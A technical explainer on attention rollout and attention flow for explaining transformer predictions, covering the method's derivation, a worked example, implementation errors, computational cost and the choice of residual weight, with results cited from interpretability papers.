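# Attention rollout, attention flow and other ways of combining attention across layers

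## What these maps are and why one layer's attention is not enough

Attention rollout and attention flow are two methods for estimating which parts of an input reached the output of a transformer, the neural network architecture behind current language models and many image classifiers. A transformer computes many tables of attention weights, which set how much each part of the input draws on every other part. Both methods condense those tables into one score per piece of input, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap over an image or a sentence. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) introduced both methods. Later variants weight the attention by gradients or pass the score of one class backwards through the entire network.

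### The parts of a vision transformer

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied a text transformer to images almost unchanged. ViT-Base, one of the image classifiers it introduced, cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. A trained linear map turns each patch into a vector of 768 numbers, and the model adds another trained vector that encodes the patch's position in the image. Each patch is then a token. (In a language model, a token is a word or a piece of one.) The model also adds a CLS token, which corresponds to no part of the image, to the start of the sequence. That makes 197 positions, each holding a vector that the model updates through 12 layers.

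The classifier takes only the final state of the CLS token as input, so any information in the image that affects the label must have reached that token at some layer.

Every layer has an attention step followed by a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention step runs 12 heads side by side. Within a head, each position computes three vectors of 64 numbers from its current state: a query, a key and a value. Comparing the queries with the keys gives the attention matrix,

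$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{64}}\right),$$

a table with 197 rows and 197 columns. Row $i$ holds the weights with which position $i$ reads from every position, itself included, and each row sums to 1. The head's output at position $i$ is the weighted sum of the value vectors, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$. The layer then joins the 12 head outputs end to end and multiplies them by one more trained matrix, the output projection.

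The result does not replace what was at the position before. The layer adds it to the old vector, and this addition is the residual connection. The MLP comes next, works on each position separately, and has a residual connection of its own. With $z$ for the states of all positions and LN for a normalization that rescales them, a layer computes

$$z' = z + \mathrm{Attention}(\mathrm{LN}(z)), \qquad z_{\text{next}} = z' + \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z')).$$

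Only the attention step moves information from one position to another, so attention matrices look like a natural record of where the output came from. But a model with twelve layers of twelve heads produces 144 matrices, or about 5.6 million weights, for a single image.

### What a late layer attends to

The simplest way to make a map is to use only the last attention layer: average its heads, take the CLS row, drop the entry for CLS itself, and arrange the remaining 196 numbers on the 14 by 14 grid. Researchers still publish such maps. *Lightweight frequency-aware hybrid vision transformer for fine-grained plant disease recognition* shows final-layer attention for six models on pictures of diseased leaves, with a warning not to read the maps as outlines of the lesions.

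An attention weight in layer 12 refers to a position, but by then that position no longer holds information from only its own patch. Suppose the CLS token attends strongly to position 50, which earlier layers have filled mostly with information from patch 120. The heatmap will highlight patch 50 even though the information came mostly from patch 120, and the last layer's attention matrix alone can't show this.

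In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured how far this mixing goes in BERT-Base, the language model from which ViT-Base takes its dimensions. They ran 408 examples through it, computed how sensitive each position's vector was to each input token (the size of the gradient), and converted these values to shares of the total. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% at layer 6 and 10.7% after the last layer. In the last two layers, 30% of positions were more sensitive to some other token than to their own.

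In the same experiments, a simple linear map trained to recover the input token from the final vector picked the right token out of the sentence 93% of the time. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because a position can keep enough of a trace to identify its original token while most of what shapes its content comes from other tokens. That mixing is a problem for heatmaps, since attention in late layers runs between mixtures. These figures come from text, in sequences of 58 tokens on average. The shares for image patches may well differ, but the mechanism is the same.

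Abnar and Zuidema showed that this makes raw attention a less reliable indicator of a word's importance. They trained a transformer with 6 layers and 8 heads to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the verb should agree with "key", not "cabinets". The model was right in 96% of cases. But in their examples, the CLS token's attention was almost uniform above the third layer, even though some words plainly mattered more than others. They also ranked words by how much blanking out each one changed the probability of the correct answer, and compared this ranking with the CLS token's attention. The rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer, near zero or slightly negative in the next three, and 0.29 in the last.

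It makes sense that the first layer came out best, since only its weights refer to actual input tokens. But those weights leave out everything that happens in later layers, so the first layer gives only a partial view, as the last layer does. Averaging over all layers does not help much either. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020) object in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* that averaging blurs the signal and ignores the different roles that layers play.

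The task is to turn $L \times H$ attention matrices, for $L$ layers and $H$ heads, into one score per input token by tracing content back through the layers to where it entered. Attention rollout multiplies the matrices, treating each weight as the proportion of content passed on. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and finds the most that the pipes could carry. On the verb task, both methods raised the last-layer correlation to about 0.7. But on a larger model trained to judge sentiment, where the comparison was with input gradients, neither they nor raw attention got above 0.15.

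### What attention matrices leave out

Raw attention has a second weakness, which combining layers does not fix. The weight $A_{ij}$ sets the proportion of the value vector $v_j$ that a position takes up, but it does not reflect how large that vector is or what the output projection does to it. A weight of 0.4 on a value vector close to zero contributes almost nothing. Chefer and colleagues call reducing a head to its attention scores "myopic".

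Brunner and colleagues made this point more precise mathematically. A head contributes $AT$ to the layer's output, where $A$ is the attention matrix and row $j$ of $T$ is the value vector of position $j$ after the output projection. In ViT-Base, $T$ has 197 rows, but they span at most 64 dimensions because a value vector has only 64 entries. Many combinations of the rows therefore sum to zero, and adding the coefficients of such a combination to a row of $A$ doesn't change the output. The row must still sum to 1, which removes at most one more dimension and leaves at least $197 - 64 - 1 = 132$ independent directions in which the weights can shift. Softmax weights are all above zero, so a small enough shift keeps them valid. In general, then, infinitely many attention matrices give the same output for a given image, and their heatmaps would differ. Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting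 the part of the matrix that cancels out, and Abnar and Zuidema mentioned the resulting "effective attention" as a possible input for their own methods.

Attention maps also leave out the MLP, which in ViT-Base has about twice as many trained weights per layer as the attention step. This is somewhat justified if the map only shows how information moves between positions, since the MLP moves none. But a map of what mattered has to account for the MLP, because it may amplify or discard whatever the attention step delivered. Rollout uses only the attention matrices, so it omits the MLP too. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of explanations for breast MRI classifiers, describes rollout as empirically motivated and without theoretical justification.

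### Three questions a heatmap might answer

People usually look at these maps to answer one of three questions, and much of the confusion in the literature comes from using a map made for one question to answer another.

Rollout and flow are built to show where information could have travelled. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) use rollout on transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, and treat it as a diagnostic of "attention-mediated propagation", not as a causal explanation. When they ranked the input variables by rollout and by a gradient-based attribution method, the two rankings agreed on some of the top variables but only weakly over the complete list, which is roughly what one should expect when two methods measure different things.

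A reader may instead want to know what the model used to score a particular class. An ImageNet classifier computes a thousand class scores from the same CLS vector, and in a photograph of a dog and a cat, different patches should support "dog" and "cat". As Chefer and colleagues point out, rollout gives the same map for an image whichever class is being explained. The map also has no sign, so a patch that counts against the label can look as bright as one that counts for it. Explaining a particular class requires some signal from the class score itself, which the gradient and relevance methods add.

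The remaining question is what a person would outline, which is the whole object, with clean edges. The model's evidence may be quite different. If a classifier recognizes boats mostly by the water around them, an accurate map of its evidence highlights the water, and will be marked wrong when compared with a hand-drawn outline of the boat. Chefer and colleagues concede that the field has not settled whether a map should cover the whole object or only the sparse spots that determine the decision, and they test against both standards.

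Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. A heatmap is faithful to the extent that its scores match what the output depends on. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement can only measure plausibility, since people who could already tell how the model worked would not need the explanation. Their worst case is a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful account of why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend. They also think perfect faithfulness is unattainable and want researchers to report degrees of it.

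The usual check on faithfulness is a perturbation test, which masks patches in the order the map ranks them and tracks the class score. If the map is faithful, masking the highest-ranked patches first should make the score collapse early, while masking the lowest-ranked first should barely change it at first. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) runs the test in both directions, masking all 196 patches one at a time.

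Combining layers does tend to improve results on this kind of test. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) compared last-layer CLS attention with full rollout on the same small vision transformer, and rollout did clearly better. On a second set of images, rollout again beat the last layer, but RISE, a method that masks random parts of the image and does not use attention, beat both. A single test does not settle much, however. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis largely about faithfulness, notes that the available tests rest on different assumptions and can give different results from one task or model to the next.

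### Where the maps turn up

Rollout came to computer vision with the vision transformer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used it to draw the attention maps for ViT-L/16 in their paper, and concluded that the model attends to image regions relevant for classification. They judged this by looking at the maps, so their evidence shows only that the maps look plausible.

Medical imaging researchers have since come to use these maps regularly. *Predicting ROS1 and ALK fusions in NSCLC from H&E slides* applies rollout to a transformer that processes lung-cancer tissue slides tile by tile, to show which regions influenced the prediction of a gene fusion. *Evaluation of vision transformers and vision foundation models for sperm morphology analysis* uses a gradient-weighted version. In *Artificial intelligence-integrated multimodal retinal imaging for early detection and risk stratification*, two senior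 retinal specialists reviewed the maps and confirmed their "clinical plausibility" in the cases that the model had classified correctly. "Plausibility" is accurate, because the review gives a reason to think the maps look right to an expert but very little reason to think they show what the model relied on.

Knights (2026), in *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost*, uses the rollout map as a training target. He tuned only the attention weights of ViT-B/16 (ViT-Base with 16-pixel patches), with a loss that pulled the rollout map towards maps of where people look and a second term that kept the final CLS state close to the original model's. The human maps came from 10,000 training images in SALICON, a dataset that uses mouse movements as a stand-in for eye tracking. After tuning, the model's maps matched the human ones better on all five measures he tried, and better than those of a control model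 trained on shuffled pairs of images and gaze maps. Classification accuracy stayed level.

The shift was consistent but small. Knights used entropy to measure how spread out the maps were. A perfectly even map of this size would have an entropy of 15.61 bits. The original model's maps averaged 15.42, the tuned model's 15.38 and the human maps 14.99, so tuning closed about a tenth of the gap between the original model's maps and the human ones.

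Knights describes the result as a gain in interpretability, and it may be one. But the two models have different heatmaps despite equal accuracy and deliberately similar final states. Perhaps the tuned model gathers its evidence from other places and arrives at the same answers. Or perhaps the rollout map can change quite freely without the output depending on it, in which case the more human-looking map is no more faithful than the old one. Masking the patches that gained weight, in both models, would help distinguish between these explanations.

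## Computing attention rollout step by step

Attention rollout needs one forward pass, the ordinary run of a model from input to output, and the attention matrices that this run produces. The rest is averaging and matrix multiplication. For an image in ViT-Base, the steps are:

1. Run the image through the model and save the attention matrices of all 12 heads in all 12 layers.
2. Average the heads of each layer, which leaves one matrix $\bar{A}^{(\ell)}$ for layer $\ell$. (Other rules for fusing heads exist, but the mean is standard.)
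3. Mix each matrix half and half with the identity matrix $I$, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere: $\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = 0.5\,\bar{A}^{(\ell)} + 0.5\,I$.
4. Multiply the matrices with the last layer on the left: $R = \hat{A}^{(12)}\hat{A}^{(11)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(1)}$.
5. Take the CLS row of $R$, which holds 197 scores.
6. Drop the first score, which belongs to CLS itself, and arrange the other 196 on the 14 by 14 grid of patches.
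7. Enlarge the grid to 224 by 224 pixels, usually with bilinear interpolation, which blends smoothly between neighbouring scores, and lay it over the image.

Abnar and Zuidema worked with text, so the last two steps adapt their method to images, as Chefer and colleagues describe. The enlargement interpolates 196 scores across 50,176 pixels, which produces the smooth edges in the finished picture but adds no information.

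The identity matrix in step 3 stands for the residual connection. Abnar and Zuidema simplify a layer to $V_{\ell+1} = V_\ell + AV_\ell = (A + I)V_\ell$, where $V_\ell$ holds the states of all positions. Each row of $A$ and of $I$ sums to 1, so the rows of $A + I$ sum to 2, and halving brings them back to 1. The factor of 0.5 therefore comes from normalization rather than from a measurement of how much the residual connection carries, so this derivation doesn't show whether 0.5 is a good value.

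### The product as a sum over paths

A model with two layers and three tokens is small enough to work through by hand. The tokens are CLS and two patches, $a$ and $b$, and rows and columns follow that order. After steps 2 and 3, suppose the two layers have the matrices

$$\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} .6 & .3 & .1 \\ 0 & .7 & .3 \\ .1 & 0 & .9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \hat{A}^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} .6 & .1 & .3 \\ .1 & .9 & 0 \\ 0 & .2 & .8 \end{pmatrix}.$$

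(The zeros stand for very small weights.) According to the top row of $\hat{A}^{(2)}$, the final CLS state is 60% the earlier CLS state, 10% the state at $a$ and 30% the state at $b$. But each of those is already a mixture, described by a row of $\hat{A}^{(1)}$. To get back to the input, rollout weights the rows of the first matrix by the entries of the second:

$$.6\,(.6, .3, .1) + .1\,(0, .7, .3) + .3\,(.1, 0, .9) = (.39, .25, .36).$$

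So patch $b$ gets a higher score than patch $a$, even though CLS put three times as much weight on $a$ as on $b$ in the first layer. We can see why by listing the paths. Content from a patch can reach the final CLS state through any of the three positions after the first layer, and each path's share is the product of its two weights.

| Position after layer 1 | From $a$ | From $b$ |
|---|---|---|
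| CLS | .6 × .3 = .18 | .6 × .1 = .06 |
| $a$ | .1 × .7 = .07 | .1 × .3 = .03 |
| $b$ | .3 × 0 = 0 | .3 × .9 = .27 |
| Total | .25 | .36 |

Most of the score of $b$ comes from the path in which position $b$ keeps its own content through the first layer and CLS attends to it in the second.

The same holds at any depth. The entry of $R$ for output position $i$ and input token $j$ is

$$R_{ij} = \sum_{k_1, \dots, k_{L-1}} \hat{A}^{(L)}_{i k_{L-1}} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1}\, \hat{A}^{(1)}_{k_1 j},$$

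a sum over every possible sequence of intermediate positions. In ViT-Base a path from one patch to the final CLS state passes through 11 intermediate states, each at one of 197 positions, so there are about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ paths per patch. Matrix multiplication adds them all up without listing them.

The rows of the product still sum to 1. For two matrices,

$$\sum_j R_{ij} = \sum_k \hat{A}^{(2)}_{ik} \sum_j \hat{A}^{(1)}_{kj} = \sum_k \hat{A}^{(2)}_{ik} = 1,$$

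and each further layer repeats the argument. One can picture a random walk that starts at CLS in the last layer and steps down one layer at a time, choosing its next position with the probabilities in the current row. The rollout score of a token is the chance that the walk ends there. In the example it ends on CLS itself with probability .39. That share goes to the CLS token's starting vector, which is the same for every image, so once step 6 has dropped it the patches share only .61.

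PyHealth, a software library for models of patient records, uses the same property to present rollout scores as a distribution over tokens such as diagnosis codes and medications. When one token covers a whole hospital visit, the library copies that token's score to every code in the visit, so the printed scores can add up to more than 1.

### Errors of order, direction and scale

Swapping the two matrices in the example changes the CLS row to

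$$.6\,(.6, .1, .3) + .3\,(.1, .9, 0) + .1\,(0, .2, .8) = (.39, .35, .26),$$

and now $a$ is ahead of $b$. This product would be right for a model that ran its second layer first. The trouble is that the result looks perfectly healthy. All scores are positive, they sum to 1, and here even the CLS token's own score is unchanged. A check on row sums will never catch the mistake, so it's worth running new code on a small example with a known answer.

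Published formulas make it easy to multiply the matrices in the wrong order. Chefer and colleagues write rollout as $\hat{A}^{(1)}\hat{A}^{(2)}\cdots\hat{A}^{(B)}$, which is correct because they number the blocks from the output, so block 1 is closest to the classifier. Copying the formula into a program that counts layers from the input gives the wrong order. Verbal descriptions can also be ambiguous. Knights multiplies the matrices "sequentially from the first to the final layer", which is correct only if each new matrix goes on the left of the running product. *An interpretable vision transformer framework for automated brain tumor classification* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by writing the product as $A_L \times A_{L-1} \times \dots \times A_1$.

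Reading a column instead of a row is another way to go wrong. The complete product in the example is

$$R = \hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} .39 & .25 & .36 \\ .06 & .66 & .28 \\ .08 & .14 & .78 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The CLS row shows where the final CLS state came from. The CLS column, (.39, .06, .08), shows how much of the CLS token's starting vector reached each position, which does not help explain a classification. Using the column by mistake is easier to notice, because a column need not sum to 1 and this one sums to .53. If a program stores attention matrices transposed, with the reading position in the columns, the CLS column is the correct one to use and the order of multiplication is reversed.

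In step 6, the program has to discard the first of the 197 scores, which belongs to the CLS token, so that the other 196 fit a 14 by 14 grid. If it discards the last score instead, the CLS token's score appears in the top left corner of the image and every patch's score moves one place along.

Leaving out the half in step 3, by contrast, only changes the scale of the result. Chefer and colleagues use $I + A$, as does *Transformers for dynamical systems learn transfer operators in-context* (2026), which applies rollout to two-layer models of time series. Since $I + A = 2\hat{A}$, the product over $L$ layers is $2^L$ times too large. The CLS row in the example becomes (1.56, 1.00, 1.44), and in ViT-Base the factor is 4,096. The factor is the same for every entry, so the ranking and the rescaled heatmap don't change. It also cancels out of the matrix's stable rank, which the time-series study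 computes to measure how many dimensions the matrix effectively uses. However, raw scores from models of different depths are not comparable without the half.

Dividing each row of $A + I$ by its sum, as the brain tumour study does, gives the same result as multiplying by one half, because the rows of $A$ sum to 1. This no longer holds if a program takes the maximum over heads or weights the attention by gradients. The row sums then differ, so dividing by them changes the relative weight of the paths.

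### Getting the matrices out of the model

Step 1 can fail because fast software avoids storing attention matrices. Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, a guide to the Transformers library, explains that basic attention builds the full matrix in memory, while optimized versions rearrange the calculation to reduce memory traffic. By default, the library uses a PyTorch function that returns only the attention output, according to PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.scaled dot product attention*. A user who asks for the weights may therefore get a list of twelve empty entries. Loading the model with the library's "eager" setting restores the basic calculation. If a model has no such setting, one can save the queries and keys and recompute each head's attention matrix from them.

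PyTorch's `MultiheadAttention` layer returns the attention weights only if `need_weights` is on, and the documentation recommends turning it off for speed. The layer also averages the heads by default, which suits standard rollout, but anyone who wants to combine them differently has to turn the averaging off.

The saved weights should be those from after the softmax. The Keras tutorial *Investigating Vision Transformer representations* uses a version of ViT-B/16 that returns these weights for every head and layer along with the prediction. Before the softmax, the scores can be negative and their rows don't sum to 1. Rows also stop summing to 1 if someone leaves the model in training mode with dropout on the attention weights, because dropout sets random entries to zero and enlarges the others. Checking that each row sums to 1 is a good test for both problems.

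Requesting the attention weights can change what the model computes. *Fix llama model sdpa attention forward function masking bug when output_attentions=True*, a correction to the Transformers library listed on SemanticDiff, repaired a fault in how Llama language models masked positions when a user requested the weights. The programmers also fixed several other models that had copied the same code, and added tests to check that the fast and basic versions of attention give matching outputs. Anyone making a rollout map can check for this kind of fault by running the same input with and without the request for weights and comparing the predictions. If the predictions differ, the map reflects a different calculation from the one the model normally uses.

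PyHealth's rollout fails more obviously, stopping with an error if PyTorch's gradient tracking is switched off. A programmer might reasonably switch it off to save memory, since rollout uses no gradients, but PyHealth collects attention with code that it shares with gradient-based methods.

The product in step 4 requires square matrices that refer to the same tokens in every layer, which some architectures don't produce. *CanopyFormer* (2026), which maps forest cover, builds on SegFormer, which shortens the list of keys and values in its first three stages and so produces rectangular matrices there. Only the two blocks of the last stage meet both requirements, so *CanopyFormer* limits its rollout to them.

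### How scaling can make a flat map look sharp

Before showing the map, most programs apply min-max scaling:

$$s'_j = \frac{s_j - \min(s)}{\max(s) - \min(s)}.$$

The lowest score becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, however close together they were. In the three-token example, the patch scores .25 and .36 turn into 0 and 1, as if $a$ had contributed nothing. In a real map the scores might run only from 0.0030 to 0.0032, and the picture would still use the whole range of colours.

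The brain tumour study scales each map to between 0 and 1, enlarges it, and lays it over the MRI scan in the jet palette, which runs from blue to red. Every scan therefore gets a red region, even when rollout barely distinguishes one patch from another, and a radiologist cannot tell from the picture whether the differences are large or small. Printing the lowest and highest scores beside the map would help. Another option is to express each score as a multiple of the average patch score and use one colour scale for all images, so that patches with nearly equal scores have nearly the same colour.

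### What the multiplication costs

Abnar and Zuidema's recursion for rollout takes $O(d\,n^3)$ time for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, because it multiplies two $n$ by $n$ matrices at each layer, and each product takes $n^3$ multiplications by the standard method. They give the time as $O(d\,n^2)$, which is too low for the recursion as written.

The stated figure is right for a heatmap that needs only the CLS row. The computation can start with the CLS row of the last layer's matrix, multiply it by the matrix of the layer below, and continue down to the first layer. Each step multiplies a single row by a matrix, which takes $n^2$ multiplications, and the final scores are identical to those from multiplying the full matrices.

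For ViT-Base, the 11 full products take about 84 million multiplications and the row method about 430,000. Both are small next to the forward pass, which needs around 17 billion. An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 4,096 patches at the same patch size, so the full products take roughly 760 billion multiplications and the row method 185 million. Memory may run out before computing time becomes a problem, because the 144 attention matrices for such an image hold 2.4 billion weights, or nearly 10 gigabytes at four bytes each. It therefore makes sense to average the heads of each layer as soon as the layer has run.

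### What the formula leaves out

In *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026), which examines a gradient-weighted successor, rollout is "essentially a simplification of the model" that keeps attention and residual connections and drops everything else. Writing out the real attention step shows how much that is:

$$z' = z + \sum_{h=1}^{12} A_h\,\mathrm{LN}(z)\,W^V_h W^O_h.$$

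Here $A_h$ is the attention matrix of head $h$, $W^V_h$ is the trained matrix that computes its value vectors, and $W^O_h$ is its part of the output projection. Rollout replaces this formula with $z' = (I + \bar{A})z$. The replacement would be exact if the normalization LN left its input unchanged and each head's value and output matrices together just multiplied every vector by $1/12$. If the MLP also added nothing, the final CLS state would be a weighted sum of the input vectors, with weights proportional to the rollout scores.

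No ViT-Base model can meet these conditions, however it is trained, because each head projects a 768-dimensional vector down to 64 dimensions and must discard most of it. The matrix $W^V_h$ determines which part the head keeps, but rollout doesn't use that matrix. For example, a head might give a patch a high attention weight but pass on only its colour.

Ignoring the signs of contributions can distort the scores more than ignoring their sizes. All entries of $\hat{A}$ are zero or positive, so no path can lower a token's score. Real value vectors can point in opposite directions, and Chefer and colleagues object that contributions which should cancel out can then produce a high score. Suppose, in the three-token example, that each state is a single number and that the second layer flips the sign of the value CLS receives from position $b$. The path worth .27 now contributes $-.27$, and the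 total for patch $b$ is $.06 + .03 - .27 = -.18$. Rollout still gives $b$ a score of .36 and ranks it above $a$, whose true total is .25.

PyHealth's function accepts a class number so that it can be used in place of class-specific methods, but the number has no effect on a rollout map. A user who requests maps for two diagnoses gets the same map twice, and could easily conclude that the model relies on the same records for both.

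*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* uses rollout because it stays closer to how the model routes information than methods that use gradients. This is a fair reason to use it when the question is where information could have travelled. Abnar and Zuidema wanted a method that needs only attention weights and works on any task, and they warned readers to interpret the scores with caution because of the "many simplifying assumptions" behind them.

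## Choosing the weight of the residual connection

Standard rollout gives the residual connection and attention a weight of one half each in every layer. The equal weights come from Abnar and Zuidema's model of a layer as the sum $V + AV$, which treats a position's old content and the content that attention adds as if they had the same size.

### What the equal split assumes

The sum also leaves out the value and output projections. *DAVE* (2026), an attribution method for vision transformers, includes them in its version of the attention step.

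Suppose, for simplicity, that the projections only multiply every vector by some number $c$. The layer then computes $V + cAV = (I + cA)V$, the rows of $I + cA$ sum to $1 + c$, and dividing by that sum gives

$$\hat{A} = \alpha I + (1-\alpha)A, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+c}.$$

With $c = 1$ this is standard rollout. If attention adds vectors a quarter as large as the ones already there, $\alpha$ is 0.8, and if they are a ninth as large, it is 0.9. Real projections do more than rescale, but the formula shows what the residual weight $\alpha$ stands for: the size of the old content relative to what attention adds, which one can measure. (Some papers use the symbol for the other share. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, and *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) both write $\alpha$ for the weight of attention, so their 0.1 is 0.9 here.)

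Critics noticed early that nobody had measured how much the residual connection contributes. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, object that Abnar and Zuidema assumed equal contributions "without any justification", and *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) makes the same complaint. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* and Biccari and colleagues still used a weight of one half in 2026, though Biccari and colleagues caution that $I + A$ describes a layer only schematically.

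### How the weight sets the number of attention steps

Multiplying out two layers shows what $\alpha$ does to the map:

$$\hat{A}^{(2)}\hat{A}^{(1)} = \alpha^2 I + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left(A^{(1)} + A^{(2)}\right) + (1-\alpha)^2 A^{(2)}A^{(1)}.$$

Each layer contributes either the identity, with weight $\alpha$, or its attention matrix, with weight $1-\alpha$. With $L$ layers, there are $\binom{L}{r}$ ways to pick the attention matrix exactly $r$ times, each with weight $\alpha^{L-r}(1-\alpha)^r$. The number of attention steps on a path therefore follows a binomial distribution with mean $L(1-\alpha)$. For a model with 12 layers, the total weight divides as follows.

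| $\alpha$ | Mean steps | No step | One | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 0.02% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 98.1% |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 6.9% | 20.6% | 28.3% | 44.2% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 28.2% | 37.7% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

A path without attention steps ends where it began, so in an image classifier all of its weight goes to the CLS token's own score. Paths with attention steps can also end there, because a position also attends to itself. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* uses the same expansion for untrained language models in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. In these models, the term without attention steps produces an isolated spike at the last token of the text.

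At $\alpha = 0.9$, paths with exactly one attention step together carry more weight than paths with any other number of steps. Their sum is the raw attention of all layers added together, so as $\alpha$ approaches 1, the ranking of patches approaches the one from averaging raw attention over layers. Chefer and colleagues rejected that average as too blurred. But if attention adds little at each layer, most positions still hold mainly their own content when later layers attend to them, and the average is a better approximation than this criticism suggests. Setting $\alpha = 0.5$ amounts to assuming that content typically passes through six rounds of mixing. Which assumption is right depends on the trained model.

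### What changes in the map

In the three-token example used to explain rollout, the CLS token's raw attention to (CLS, $a$, $b$) is (.2, .6, .2) in the first layer and (.2, .2, .6) in the second. Repeating the calculation with other residual weights gives these scores.

| $\alpha$ | CLS | $a$ | $b$ | $b$ divided by $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no residual) | .16 | .20 | .64 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | .39 | .25 | .36 | 1.4 |
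| 0.9 | .848 | .074 | .078 | 1.06 |

Patch $b$ leads in all three maps, but its lead shrinks from more than threefold to 6% as the residual weight rises. In the expansion, the CLS token's direct attention to each patch adds up to .8 over the two layers, so the patches tie on one-step paths. The lead of $b$ comes entirely from paths with two attention steps, which contribute little when the residual weight is high. Min-max scaling would make all three maps look the same.

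The tie also means that a small change in the attention can reverse the ranking. If the CLS token attends a little less to itself and a little more to $a$ in the first layer, its row becomes (.1, .7, .2). Then $b$ still leads by .36 to .28 at $\alpha = 0.5$, but $a$ leads by .083 to .078 at $\alpha = 0.9$. The ranking changes at about $\alpha = 0.81$.

Rola gives a simpler case, in which two tokens attend only to each other. After one layer, the first position has a score of $\alpha$ for its own token and $1-\alpha$ for the other. Its own token therefore scores higher if the weight $\alpha$ is above 0.5 and lower if it is below 0.5. At 0.5, both positions have the scores (.5, .5), so the map doesn't distinguish them.

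### How much a position keeps in trained language models

Kobayashi and colleagues measured the split in BERT and RoBERTa, two families of language models trained to fill in masked words. They wrote the output of each attention block, including its residual connection and the normalization after it, as an exact sum of one vector from each input position and a constant vector. They then compared the length of the summed vectors from all other positions with the length of the vector from the position itself, which arrives through the residual connection and through attention to itself. The context-mixing ratio is the first length divided by the sum of both.

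On 992 passages from Wikipedia, the ratio averaged 18.8% in BERT-Base and 16.2% in RoBERTa-Base. Rollout's equal split implies 48.6% and 47.9%. (These are slightly below 50% because some attention stays at its own position.)

Converting a ratio into a residual weight requires excluding each token's attention to itself. In BERT-Base, 97.1% of the attention goes to other positions, so $(1-\alpha) \times 0.971$ should equal the ratio, 0.188, and $\alpha$ is about 0.81. The same calculation for other models, using averages over layers and tokens, gives these rough equivalents.

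| Model | Layers | Measured mixing | Equivalent $\alpha$ | Mean attention steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Tiny | 2 | 37.3% | 0.60 | 0.8 |
| BERT-Base | 12 | 18.8% | 0.81 | 2.3 |
| BERT-Large | 24 | 14.9% | 0.85 | 3.7 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 12 | 16.2% | 0.83 | 2.0 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 24 | 19.7% | 0.80 | 4.9 |

For BERT-Large, standard rollout would assume 12 attention steps rather than about four.

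The average was stable across 25 copies of BERT-Base trained from different random starts (17.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points) and across four text collections. Single positions varied far more, from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-Base. Masked words, which the model has to guess from their surroundings, took in more context than other tokens in the middle and late layers. Early layers generally mixed more than late ones, but the CLS token in BERT-Base mixed most in one of the last two layers. Since a heatmap usually starts from the CLS row, one average for the whole model may be a poor choice where it affects the map most.

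Kobayashi and colleagues found that attention adds so little partly because large attention weights often fall on tokens whose projected vectors are small. They also found that in BERT-Base the value and output projections shrink a typical vector to 0.88 of its length. The normalization after the sum reduces attention's contribution a bit further. Shrinking by the projections cannot be the general explanation, because in RoBERTa-Base they lengthen a typical vector by 30% and the mixing ratio is still lower than BERT-Base's.

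A different definition of "share" gives a very different number. Under the gradient measure of Brunner and colleagues, a position's own token accounts for a median of only 30.6% after the first layer of BERT-Base. Kobayashi and colleagues object that a gradient ignores the size of the vector that the model passes on. The gradient measure also sums the sizes of many separate influences, while the mixing ratio takes the length of their combined vector, in which opposing contributions cancel. Unlike the mixing ratio, the gradient measure covers the MLP. So 0.8 is a reasonable estimate for these models under one sensible definition, but it should not be treated as a universal value.

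### Whether a measured weight improves the map

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022) tested this most directly in *GlobEnc*. They measured a mixing ratio $r_i$ for every token in every layer of BERT-Base, this time including the second normalization, which follows the MLP. To put the ratios into rollout, they set the diagonal of the head-averaged attention matrix to zero, rescaled each row to sum to 1, multiplied row $i$ by $r_i$, and added $1 - r_i$ on the diagonal. Setting the diagonal to zero avoids counting each position's attention to itself twice, since $1 - r_i$ already includes it.

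They compared the resulting scores with a gradient-based ranking of the input words on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) and detecting hate speech (HateXplain). The table shows the average rank correlations for rollout on attention weights.

| Residual connection in rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
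| Left out | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Fixed at one half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Measured for each token and layer | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |

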